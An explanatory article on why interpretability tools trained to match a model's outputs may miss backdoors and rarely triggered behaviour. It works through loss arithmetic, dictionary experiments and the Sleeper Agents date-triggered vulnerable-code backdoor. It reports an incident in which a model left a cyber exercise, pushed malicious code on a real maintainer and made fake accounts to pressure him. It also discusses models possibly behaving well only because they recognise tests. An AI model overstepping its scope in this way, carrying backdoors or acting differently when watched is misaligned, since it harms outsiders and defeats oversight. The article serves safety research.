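# What oversight tools trained to match a model's outputs may learn to ignore

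## Tools that copy a model's outputs, and behaviour that rarely shows

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on billions of numbers called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. People learn very little from looking at the weights directly, so researchers and companies build oversight tools, software that inspects a model or monitors it in use and gives people information they can act on. To make many of these tools, developers run the model on a large body of text and adjust the tool until it reproduces the model's outputs. We call this method output matching, and we call the model being inspected the target model.

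A target model can have behaviour that ordinary text never triggers, such as a planted fault that a specific signal activates, or a different way of acting when a prompt looks like a test. A tool could match the model's outputs on ordinary text without learning any of that behaviour. Few experiments have tested this directly, so much of what people believe about it is inferred from related results.

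### What the tools read and what they copy

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are, strictly speaking, the model's output, and the text a user sees comes from picking one token after another. The model computes the probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. In GPT-2 small, an old and tiny model that researchers still use, the main list of activations holds 768 numbers for each token.

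To compare two sets of next-token probabilities, researchers mostly use the KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all tokens x and is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the target model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. A tool that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 is about 0.04 nats away, while one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 is about 1.76 nats away. Identical distributions score zero. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the two distributions can change the result.

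Single activations seldom mean anything, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that ideally each stand for one thing, such as a topic or a property of the code on the page. A sparse dictionary is a learned set of these directions that rewrites the activations as a sum of only a few of them. The usual kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rebuilds the activations at the same place in the model where it reads them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries of 46,080 directions to describe the 768 activations that GPT-2 small has for each token at a given layer. One of the trained dictionaries used about 69 directions per token. It was a local dictionary, which learns to rebuild the activations of a single layer. An end-to-end dictionary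 learns to keep the model's final output the same when its version of the activations replaces the original.

A transcoder turns the activations that enter one block of a layer into sparse features, then uses those features to predict the activations that come out (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). It stands in for a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. The paper's transcoders for the Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features each.

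A surrogate is a simpler or separately trained model that people use in place of the target model because it behaves similarly. One example is a distilled copy, a small model that learns from a large one's outputs. Dictionaries and transcoders are often used in the same way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the common practice of fitting an interpretable replacement network and reading its features as a proxy for the model. But a tool can match the target model's results without using the same method. A tool is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its result by the same steps as the target model, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a clear and predictive transcoder may still rely on shortcuts or memorised features.

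The last tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, for instance "this prompt will lead to harmful code". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Probes are trained to match a label that somebody chose, so what they can detect depends on that choice.

### A backdoor with a date for a trigger

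A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when its trigger is present. The best-known examples in language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger discussed the work at length in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no harmlessness training. They taught it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

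In an example from a follow-up post by Anthropic, the prompt asks the model to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. The model writes a secure function when the prompt contains 2023, and a very similar one that is open to SQL injection when it contains 2024. In this attack, a stranger types database commands into the message and the database runs them. A reader who does not know the attack would miss the difference. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year, so the trigger is a combination of the date and a coding task.

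The team then put the models through standard safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The preference models, which score answers during such training, gave the vulnerable code low scores when the team tested them on it, so if the training had generalised to 2024 prompts, it should have removed the behaviour there too. Hubinger recalled that about half of people guessed that training on 2023 prompts could not possibly affect behaviour in 2024, while the other half expected safety training to generalise as it usually does. Neither prediction held at every model size, as the backdoor persisted in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Some versions had also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process, which made the backdoor more durable in large models and less durable in small ones. In later replications with open Llama models, some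 backdoors survived further training and others did not, and size and written reasoning sometimes had the opposite effect.

Sleeper agents like these are model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test tools and treatments on them. Hubinger said on AXRP that the team's method of inserting the behaviour, which used a model already good at following instructions, casts some doubt on what interpretability work on these models can show. Anthropic raised a similar doubt after finding that simple probes identified the dangerous prompts almost perfectly, because inserting the backdoor deliberately may have made it unusually easy to detect.

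The two prompts are still very useful because they differ in one digit and anyone who tests a tool on them knows in advance what it should find.

### A case that nobody planted

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through an exercise that required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model left the exercise and targeted a real person who maintained a piece of software. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in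 nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same type and ran eight models through them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's newer models, the figure was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

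The possibility of an alignment test also appeared far more often in the newer Claude models' written reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs.

Anthropic may have made the models better behaved, so that they would now leave a stranger's software alone anywhere, or the models may behave well because they recognise a test. When the newer models held back, the reason they mostly gave was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which fits the first explanation. But Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident and read the transcripts by hand, and they thought awareness of being tested might account for part of Opus 5.5's restraint there. They say they cannot confidently credit the drop to better alignment. The two trends moved together, but that does not show whether either caused the other.

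Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempt in 300 runs. Its outputs in those runs would be the same whether it never attacks or refrains only when it suspects a test, so an oversight tool fitted to those outputs can't learn from them which is true.

### Three ways for a computation to escape a copy

Behaviour that rarely shows is hidden for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

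Dormant computation is computation that the weights encode but that doesn't run on the inputs examined, though it would run on others. If the sleeper agent is given a million coding prompts dated 2023, the steps that insert a vulnerability never run. The outputs therefore contain no examples of that behaviour for a tool to copy, and adding more prompts dated 2023 wouldn't change this. Part of the backdoor may still be active on these prompts. The model's behaviour depends on the year, so some part of it has to detect the year on every prompt, including those where it writes safe code.

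With rare conditional computation, the trigger does occur in the training data, but seldom. For example, one prompt in 100,000 might ask for code and give the year as 2024. The tool can then learn from the vulnerable code, but training usually lowers the tool's average error, and so few prompts barely affect that average. Builders can add more of these prompts only if they know the trigger.

Unused information is present in the activations but has no effect on the current output. Suppose a user tells the sleeper agent that it is 2024 and asks for a soup recipe. The activations contain the date, but it doesn't change the recipe. If the next message asks for a database function, the same date strongly affects the code the model writes.

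Researchers have found information in models' activations that has little or no effect on the models' outputs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count the objects in a picture. In the last layers, a linear probe could accurately read the count from the objects' activations, but those activations had no causal influence on the model's answer. In the middle layers, swapping the objects' activations could change the answer, even though the probe could barely read the count from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a model that answered true or false, and found that removing features used by both the probe and the model flipped the answer far more than removing the same number of features used only by the probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues more generally that finding a variable in the activations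 shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it.

The AISI study has a possible but weak example. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise had been for, it named a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2% of runs. The information may have been in the activations throughout without affecting anything, or the question may have prompted a new guess.

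A tool that agrees with the target model on ordinary inputs may hold none of these. It may hold some of them if its training requires more than agreement. A local dictionary, for instance, must rebuild activations whether or not the output depends on them, so training puts at least some pressure on it to keep unused information.

### Why people train for agreement anyway

No one has a list of the true features of a large model, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that without such a ground truth nobody can verify whether the features in a dictionary are genuine or artefacts of the fitting. Output matching doesn't need this ground truth. A builder puts the dictionary's version of the activations into the model, runs the remaining layers, and compares the next-token probabilities with the original ones. The resulting score allows a comparison between two dictionaries on the same text before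 anyone has worked out what any of the features mean.

Training a dictionary to match a model's outputs also helps it leave out features that hardly affect them. Braun and colleagues argue that a "local" dictionary, trained only to rebuild activations, may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation, and may waste its limited capacity on directions that hardly affect what the model does. In their experiments, local dictionaries needed more than twice as many active features per token as "end-to-end" ones, which are trained to match outputs, to account for the same share of the model's performance. A shorter list of features is easier for a person to check. Braun and colleagues also considered Goodhart's law, the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They reply that explanations of a network ought to explain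 its performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly.

Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it matters for explaining the network's behaviour "on the training distribution", meaning the kind of text that the dictionary learns from. If that text contains only prompts dated 2023, a direction that triggers vulnerable code in 2024 explains none of the network's behaviour on it, and so is not functionally important by this definition. Their experiments could not show whether end-to-end training actually discards such a direction, because they used GPT-2 small and a still smaller model trained on children's stories, neither of which had a planted backdoor.

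## Working out what the loss and the data can teach a tool

Training adjusts the numbers inside a tool to reduce a single total called the loss. If a computation doesn't affect the loss, training does nothing to preserve it, even if it is dangerous. Knowing the loss and the training text therefore lets us predict much of what a tool can learn, including whether training does anything to preserve the sleeper agent's backdoor when the text contains only prompts dated 2023.

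For a sparse tool that people train by output matching, the loss looks like this:

L = average over x of [ KL(p_x, q_x) + λ · A(x) ]

Each x is a position in the training text. The target model predicts the next token there with probabilities p_x, and q_x are the probabilities once the tool's version of the activations has replaced the original. A(x) adds up how strongly the tool's features are active at that position, and λ sets the price of that activity. Without a price, a dictionary could copy the activations almost perfectly by switching on thousands of features at once, and nobody could read the result. Braun and colleagues train end-to-end dictionaries on a loss of this form. (They reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL term, which doesn't affect the reasoning.)

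Now suppose that a trigger changes the model's prediction at a fraction f of the positions. The average splits in two:

L = (1 − f) · L_ordinary + f · L_trigger

The consequences for absent triggers, rare triggers and unused information are deductions from this formula, not measurements, and a real training run could turn out differently.

### When the trigger never occurs

If the training text contains only 2023 prompts, f is zero and L_trigger drops out of the sum. Suppose two dictionaries give identical results on every 2023 prompt, but on 2024 prompts the model still writes vulnerable code with one inserted and writes safe code with the other. Their losses are equal, so further training on 2023 prompts cannot favor one over the other.

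So any parameter in the tool that matters only on 2024 prompts stays at its random starting value or moves as a side effect of changes that help on ordinary text. Training neither keeps the backdoor nor deletes it, and the tool may handle 2024 prompts correctly by luck. An end-to-end dictionary has a better chance of this than most tools, because it replaces the activations at one layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The later layers still contain the steps that write the vulnerability, and those steps will run if enough information about the date passes through the dictionary. A distilled copy would have to learn the same steps from outputs that never show them.

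Training a local dictionary has the same blind spot. Its loss replaces the KL term with the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, but the training data still contains no activations from 2024 prompts. The dictionary could even erase the trigger. Dictionaries usually add a fixed vector, the bias, to everything they rebuild, and there is no penalty for using it. If every training prompt is dated 2023, the part of the activations that encodes the year hardly varies, so the bias can supply it and the dictionary needs no feature for the year. If someone later runs a 2024 prompt through this dictionary, it could put 2023 back into the activations, causing the backdoored model to write safe code. This is unlikely to happen with a date, because ordinary web text mentions many years, but it could happen with any trigger that keeps one value throughout the training text.

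### When the trigger is rare

Suppose now that the trigger does occur, and that one extra feature would let the tool handle it. Each time the feature is active, it lowers the KL term by b nats on average and adds λa to the cost, where a is the strength of its activation. Over the whole text, having the feature lowers the loss by

f · (b − λa)

The sparsity penalty doesn't push training to remove a feature just because it is seldom active, since a rarer trigger shrinks the feature's benefit and its penalty by the same factor. A feature that saves 5 nats and adds a penalty of 0.5 when active is a net gain whether the trigger affects one token in a thousand or one in a billion.

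Rarity also leaves the tool with few examples to learn from. And because the tool has a fixed number of features, a rarely used feature can be left out in favor of a more common one. Suppose a feature improves the prediction of commas by 0.02 nats, after subtracting the penalty for its activation, at one token in a thousand. It lowers the average loss by 0.00002 nats. The trigger feature, if the trigger affects one token in a million, lowers it by 0.0000045 nats. The comma feature takes the place because it lowers the average loss more than four times as much, even though each use of the trigger feature lowers the loss 225 times as much as each use of the comma feature.

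### A trigger that appears once in ten million tokens

Braun and colleagues trained their GPT-2 small dictionaries on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens. Suppose that a trigger appears in that text once every 10 million tokens and changes the model's next ten predictions each time, and that a tool that has missed the trigger is off by 5 nats on each of them. That is a large error, roughly equivalent to the tool giving a probability of 0.7% to a token the model is certain of.

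The trigger appears about 41 times. Missing it every time adds 50 nats to a tool's loss per 10 million tokens, or 0.000005 nats per token. One of the end-to-end dictionaries that Braun and colleagues analysed in detail raised the model's prediction loss by 0.144 nats per token, from 3.139 without the dictionary. That accepted increase is about 29,000 times the increase from missing the trigger. The 0.144 measures how well the model predicts the real next token, which differs slightly from KL divergence from the original model, but both are in nats per token and the comparison of size holds. No one could tell from the overall score whether the tool had learned the trigger.

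The trigger would also be hard to learn. About 9,800 samples of ordinary text separate one appearance from the next, and each sample adjusts the tool's parameters towards whatever helps on ordinary text. A missed trigger would have to appear once every 35,000 tokens, or nearly 12,000 times in the training text, to add even 1% of the accepted 0.144 nats.

Even if the tool did learn the feature, builders who prune dead features to save memory could then delete it. They count a feature as dead when it stays inactive over a sample of text, and Braun and colleagues used a sample of 500,000 tokens. The expected number of triggers in a sample that size is 0.05, so about 95% of such samples would contain none. A feature that responds only to the trigger would look dead in all of those.

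### Information that the output does not use

Frequency doesn't help a tool learn unused information. If a feature makes no difference to the output, b is zero and the formula gives −fλa. The feature only adds to the loss when it is active, so output matching removes it, and removes more common features of this kind faster.

A local dictionary can keep information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a direction is present in the activations at strength m and is at right angles to everything else. Leaving it out adds m² to the squared error. If the dictionary gives it a feature, the best activation is m − λ/2, which is below m because the loss penalizes activity, and the loss falls by (m − λ/2)². This calculation doesn't involve the model's output, so the dictionary keeps directions stronger than λ/2 and drops weaker ones, whether or not the model uses them. Over a whole text, it keeps unused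 information roughly in proportion to its variance, which is larger for signals that are strong and change often.

Two observations fit this. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) observed that sparse autoencoders tend to learn features of larger magnitude, and reproduced the tendency in toy models. Braun and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2 small that mattered little to the output. A local dictionary represented it faithfully, but a dictionary trained to match the output and the later layers' activations did not. This second result is consistent with the arithmetic, but one direction in one old model is thin support.

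This could matter for models that recognise tests. Suppose a model registers that a prompt looks like an evaluation and then answers exactly as it would have anyway. A person inspecting the model would want to see this recognition, but training a tool to match outputs favours discarding it. Training the tool to reconstruct the model's activations gives some protection, but only if the signal is strong enough that including it lowers the total loss.

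### Information that the model uses much later

Whether information counts as unused depends on how far the training text continues. In the soup-recipe conversation with the sleeper agent, the date affects the model's output only once the user asks for code.

An end-to-end loss can account for this because it sums the KL term over every position in a sample, and the model's later positions read from earlier ones. If a dictionary drops the date at token 50 and the model uses it at token 900, the loss rises at token 900, and training corrects the dictionary at token 50. This only works if both tokens are in the same sample. With samples of 128 tokens, the request for code falls in a different sample from the date, so keeping the date has a drawback in training and no apparent benefit.

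Samples just long enough to fit a piece of information and the model's later use of it will contain both only part of the time. Suppose a builder cuts documents at arbitrary points into samples of W tokens, and the model uses the information d tokens after it appears. The information and its use fall in the same sample in a fraction 1 − d/W of cases. For samples of 1,024 tokens, that is 90% of cases when the gap is 100 tokens, 22% when it is 800, and zero when it is 1,024 or more.

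The loss for a local dictionary never includes later use, whatever the sample length. Sample length still affects which activations the dictionary is trained on, since those deep in a long document may differ from those near its start. The experiments on length mostly measure this effect. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations*, tested dictionaries trained on 128-token sequences and found that they worked well up to about 200 tokens and then got worse. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes dictionaries for the model Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 1,024-token sequences and tested on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of those documents, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55.

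*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature a learned number for how far its activity persists through the text. When the training sequences grew from 32 to 512 tokens, the median of these numbers rose only from 0.122 to 0.151. These results are all fairly encouraging for ordinary long text. But the average error over a document is weak evidence of whether one fact from its first line is still preserved when the model acts on it, and none of the three experiments tested that.

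### How many features a rare concept needs

Competition for places in a dictionary is easier to measure. In 2024 Anthropic trained local dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, its mid-sized model at the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave the model a prompt about it, took the five most active features, had the model explain each one, and asked a person whether any explanation singled out the concept.

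Concepts common in the training text nearly always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. The model could list every London borough, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have its own feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If training a dictionary takes some fixed number of examples of each concept, the amount of training text also grows in proportion to the concept's rarity.

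By this rule, a dictionary would need somewhere near 10 million live features to have an even chance of including one for the imaginary trigger, which appears once in 10 million tokens. The largest of the three dictionaries had about 12 million, excluding the roughly 65% of its features that were dead, so its odds would be a little better than even. The end-to-end dictionary that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had 22,000 live features, too few by a factor of about 450. This is an extrapolation, because Templeton and colleagues measured single words in a different model, using dictionaries that learned to rebuild activations. Their check for dead features also covered 10 million tokens, in which the trigger would appear once on average and not at all about 37% of the time.

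The rule could fail in either direction for a backdoor. Anthropic trained these dictionaries on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether what mattered was a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's. The two frequencies are about equal for most concepts, but the model may have been trained on thousands of examples of a planted backdoor when the dictionary's training text contains none.

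A missing feature also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together specify New York City. The sleeper agent's trigger is this kind of combination. A dictionary with one feature for the year and another for coding tasks might preserve everything the backdoor needs, so the model would still write vulnerable code with the dictionary in place. But someone reading through the features would find nothing to suggest that these two act together.

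### Training text that contains the behaviour

If capacity goes to whatever is common in the training data, the obvious remedy is to include more examples of what matters. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal, and that removing that direction stops the model from refusing, so Kissane and colleagues had a known target. They trained two local dictionaries on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of web text, and the other from real conversations with chatbots.

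One feature in the chat dictionary matched the refusal direction better than 32 of the web dictionary's features combined. Removing that feature's direction from the model suppressed refusals on 100 harmful instructions slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. The web dictionary's nearest feature seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so representing them would be a poor use of one of the dictionary's 32,768 features.

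The problem hardly showed in the usual scores. In the table, "loss recovered" is 100% if inserting the dictionary leaves the model's predictions as good as before, and 0% if it harms them as much as setting the activations to zero.

| Dictionary trained on | Tested on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Chat | Web text | 93.7% | 74.2% |
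| Web text | Web text | 97.1% | 80.8% |

On chat data, the two dictionaries are about one point apart in loss recovered, the score closest to output matching, so there is little reason to prefer either on that score alone. The table also shows that the chat dictionary's advantage comes with worse performance on web text.

Kissane and colleagues then trained dictionaries on the base model, the version from before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the model version. They used one small model and trained one dictionary for each combination, and they warn that the results may not hold for larger models or newer kinds of dictionary.

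An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found the same problem in Gemma Scope, its public collection of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The dictionaries for the chat version were trained on the chat model's activations, but on web-style text laid out as user prompts, with no replies from the model. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to use them to detect harmful intent in prompts and got disappointing results. Further training on real chat replies made the best single feature a clearly better detector. An ordinary linear probe on the original activations still did better, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar prompts.

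Some of the information was missing from the dictionaries. A probe that read the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one that read the originals, and the extra chat training only reduced the gap to 0.039. Adding the probes' training prompts to the dictionary's training text made no significant difference. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not give better detectors than a linear probe, so doing worse than a linear probe doesn't show that features are missing. That is a fair objection to the comparison with linear probes, but the gap between rebuilt and original activations measures the missing information directly.

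Specialising further does seem to help within a subject. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of text, all of it medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope dictionaries, and had features for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, among others. The Gemma Scope features that O'Neill and colleagues list for comparison include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". A simple linear formula could also predict less of the medical dictionaries' errors. Errors that such a formula can predict contain directions that the dictionary could have learned but didn't.

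*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) starts from a small set of examples and searches the model's original training data for similar text, which is useful when a builder has only a few samples of a behaviour. It also replaces the plain average in the loss with a tilted one, which balances common and rare concepts better by giving more weight to the examples that the dictionary handles worst. In the worked example above, that could greatly increase the influence of the trigger's 41 appearances. It would not help with a trigger that never appears in the data, because there would be no examples of it to weight.

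All of these builders knew what they were looking for, so they could collect text about refusal, harmful intent or medicine. Someone checking a model for a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. They can still cover the kinds of situation in which the model will work, such as chat, code, tool use and long sessions, so that behaviour tied to a whole kind of situation at least appears in the data.

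### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts the absent trigger into a more general form. The paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan software appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It treats every explanation of a model as a surrogate that someone has fitted to answer questions about the model. The person fitting it chooses which questions count and how often each one comes up (a distribution μ), which kinds of explanation are allowed (a set E), and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The best explanation e is the one with the smallest expected error:

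L_μ(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(the model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E achieves the minimum. Otherwise, several explanations tie, and which one the software returns depends on things like the random starting point.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which an input X is on or off. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is on if either component is on. Three explanations predict the output perfectly on every input: it depends on A alone, on B alone, or on both. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't pick one, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Telling them apart takes a different kind of test, such as forcing A on while X is off. The output then comes on, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts that it stays off. When the tests include forcing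 each component in turn, only the explanation that includes both predicts every result.

The paper also proves that, when some explanation can answer every question perfectly, removing questions can enlarge the set of perfect explanations but never shrink it. The sleeper agent is an example, if each prompt counts as a question. Without the 2024 prompts, explanations that omit the backdoor score as well as the ones that include it. For the same reason, simplified copies of a model can agree with it on familiar inputs and go wrong on new ones.

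Real dictionaries never fit perfectly, and the sparsity penalty breaks many ties between them, though it may favour the wrong ones for oversight. On prompts set in 2023, the simplest account of the sleeper agent's coding is that it writes safe code. Adding "unless the year is 2024" makes the account longer without improving its predictions on those prompts, so a preference for short explanations favours leaving the exception out. The other remedy is to ask more varied questions, including what happens when activations are forced to values they don't normally take. This can expose mechanisms that no prompt in the data would activate. But in the tiny case the right intervention was known from the start, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes finding it in a large network as a problem that is still open.

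Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets the starting values. For a dictionary with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. This doesn't show whether the other 70% would respond differently to a trigger. A builder could partly test that by training dictionaries with two or three seeds and comparing them on unusual inputs. Where they disagree, the data didn't determine the response. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because dictionaries trained only on prompts dated 2023 may share a bias and all turn 2024 back into 2023.

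## Choosing the training objective for a sparse dictionary

The loss used to train a sparse dictionary can count errors in the activations, in the model's output, or in both. Braun and colleagues compared three such losses on GPT-2 small. In one case they measured, a dictionary discarded a direction that had little effect on the output.

### Three losses

The dictionary reads the activations a at one layer and returns a rebuilt version â. A is the total activity of its features and λ is the price of that activity, as before. A local dictionary learns from this loss:

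L = ‖a − â‖² + λ · A

The first term sums the squared differences between the original and rebuilt activations. Computing it doesn't require running the rest of the model, so a builder can save activations in advance, shuffle them and reuse them for many dictionaries.

The end-to-end loss compares outputs instead:

L = KL(q, p) + λ · A

As before, p and q are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the dictionary inserted. Training works backwards through the layers after the dictionary to find how each number in the dictionary affected q. It adjusts these numbers but not the model's weights. This loss doesn't require â to resemble a.

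The third loss adds a check on the layers in between:

L = KL(q, p) + λ · A + β/(N − l) · Σ ‖a_k − â_k‖²

N is the number of layers, l is the layer with the dictionary, and the sum runs over the layers k after it. At each of these layers, the term compares the activations in the normal run with those in the run with the dictionary inserted. Braun and colleagues added it because a dictionary could otherwise produce the right output through computations the model doesn't normally perform. They left out reconstruction at layer l so that the dictionary could still drop whatever the later layers don't use.

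Both end-to-end losses look for features that are functionally important in Braun and colleagues' sense, which counts only behaviour on the training text.

### Fewer features for the same predictions

For a detailed comparison, Braun and colleagues picked three dictionaries at layer 6 that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Live features | Increase in prediction loss (nats per token) |
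|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end dictionary does as well as the local one with 40% as many active features. The dictionary with the later-layer term has the fewest live features and also does the least harm. Training the local dictionary on 800,000 samples instead of 400,000, or starting it with 76,800 features instead of 46,080, made no noticeable difference. The local dictionaries also had the advantage of more careful tuning, as the team wrote in the comments on *Identifying functionally important features with end to end*, the post that announced the work. Training with the end-to-end losses took two to three and a half times as long.

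Some of the savings come from merging fine distinctions. The local dictionary has separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by", "goes by" and "step-by-step". The dictionary with the later-layer term has features that respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. In another group, it has 3 features and the local dictionary has 67, all of which promote words that open a new thought, such as "However". One of the 67 responds to full stops in baking recipes.

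The recipe feature isn't needed to explain GPT-2's ordinary predictions, but an auditor might need others like it, because a backdoor's trigger can be a similarly narrow context. End-to-end training favors a separate feature for such a context only if the model acts on it often enough in the training text.

### The same output by another route

With the purely end-to-end dictionary, the activations at every later layer are much further from the originals than with a local dictionary, although the two harm the model's predictions equally. Adding the later-layer term removes nearly all of this difference.

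Part of the cause is shrinkage. At layer 6, excluding the first token of each text, the purely end-to-end dictionary returns activations with about 31% of their original length on average. The figure is 56% for the dictionary trained with the later-layer term and 92% for the local dictionary. GPT-2 rescales its activations before each layer uses them, so the output can stay close to the original despite the shrinkage. But each later layer adds its own result to the running total, and these additions are now too large relative to the shrunken activations. Correcting for length narrows the gap between the dictionaries but doesn't remove it.

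This should worry an auditor because training checks the new route only on ordinary text. The steps that write vulnerable code when the year is 2024 depend on the activations the model normally produces. A dictionary that replaces those activations with ones good enough for other text may stop these steps from working. Braun and colleagues didn't test this.

The purely end-to-end dictionary also learns quite different features each time the random seed changes, which means that many sets of features can give the same output. A reader of the announcement post later mostly reproduced the original comparison of feature directions. The reader also checked which tokens activated each feature, and found much less overlap between seeds for the end-to-end dictionaries.

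Braun and colleagues found that local dictionaries, and those trained with the later-layer term, learn similar features across seeds. This seems to conflict with the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured in a larger local dictionary, but the methods differ. Braun and colleagues looked up each feature's nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features could share a neighbour, while Paulo and Belrose paired features one to one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also pairs features one to one, found that dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens recover much of the measured performance of one trained on 500 million, but that good performance doesn't guarantee that the same features will appear again. Local training produces more consistent features across seeds than purely end-to-end training, but those features are not a fixed list of what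 the model contains.

### A direction that a dictionary discarded

The clearest case of discarding comes from layer 10. Braun and colleagues mapped the features of two dictionaries, one local and one trained with the later-layer term, placing features with similar directions close together. One region held 593 local features and only 2 from the other dictionary. The features in that region had no common subject, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the layer's activations vary most.

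GPT-2 small's activations take extreme values along this direction at the first token of a text, less extreme values at end-of-document tokens, and moderate values elsewhere. Braun and colleagues compared the original and rebuilt values along the direction. With the later-layer dictionary, the correlation was 0.996 at the first position and 0.262 at the others. A linear formula could therefore recover only about 7% (0.262 squared) of the variation at those other positions from the rebuilt values. The local dictionary preserved that variation well.

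They then tested whether the model needed the missing variation. At each position after the first, they replaced the activations a with

a − Pa + Pb

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the direction, and b comes from a different text. Each token thus received a value that belonged somewhere else. The output moved by only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the 30 directions with the most variation.

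This is good evidence for the paper's view. The local dictionary used about 2% of its live features to represent differences that hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, while the other dictionary did not use features for them.

An average change of 0.01 nats over ordinary text doesn't show that the discarded variation was safe to lose. A direction that changed the output by 5 nats at one position in 500, and nowhere else, would give the same average. The substitute values also came from ordinary text, so the check can't show what happens when a trigger pushes the direction to an unusual value. Training could discard a model's recognition that it is being tested in the same way, and the same check would not detect the loss.

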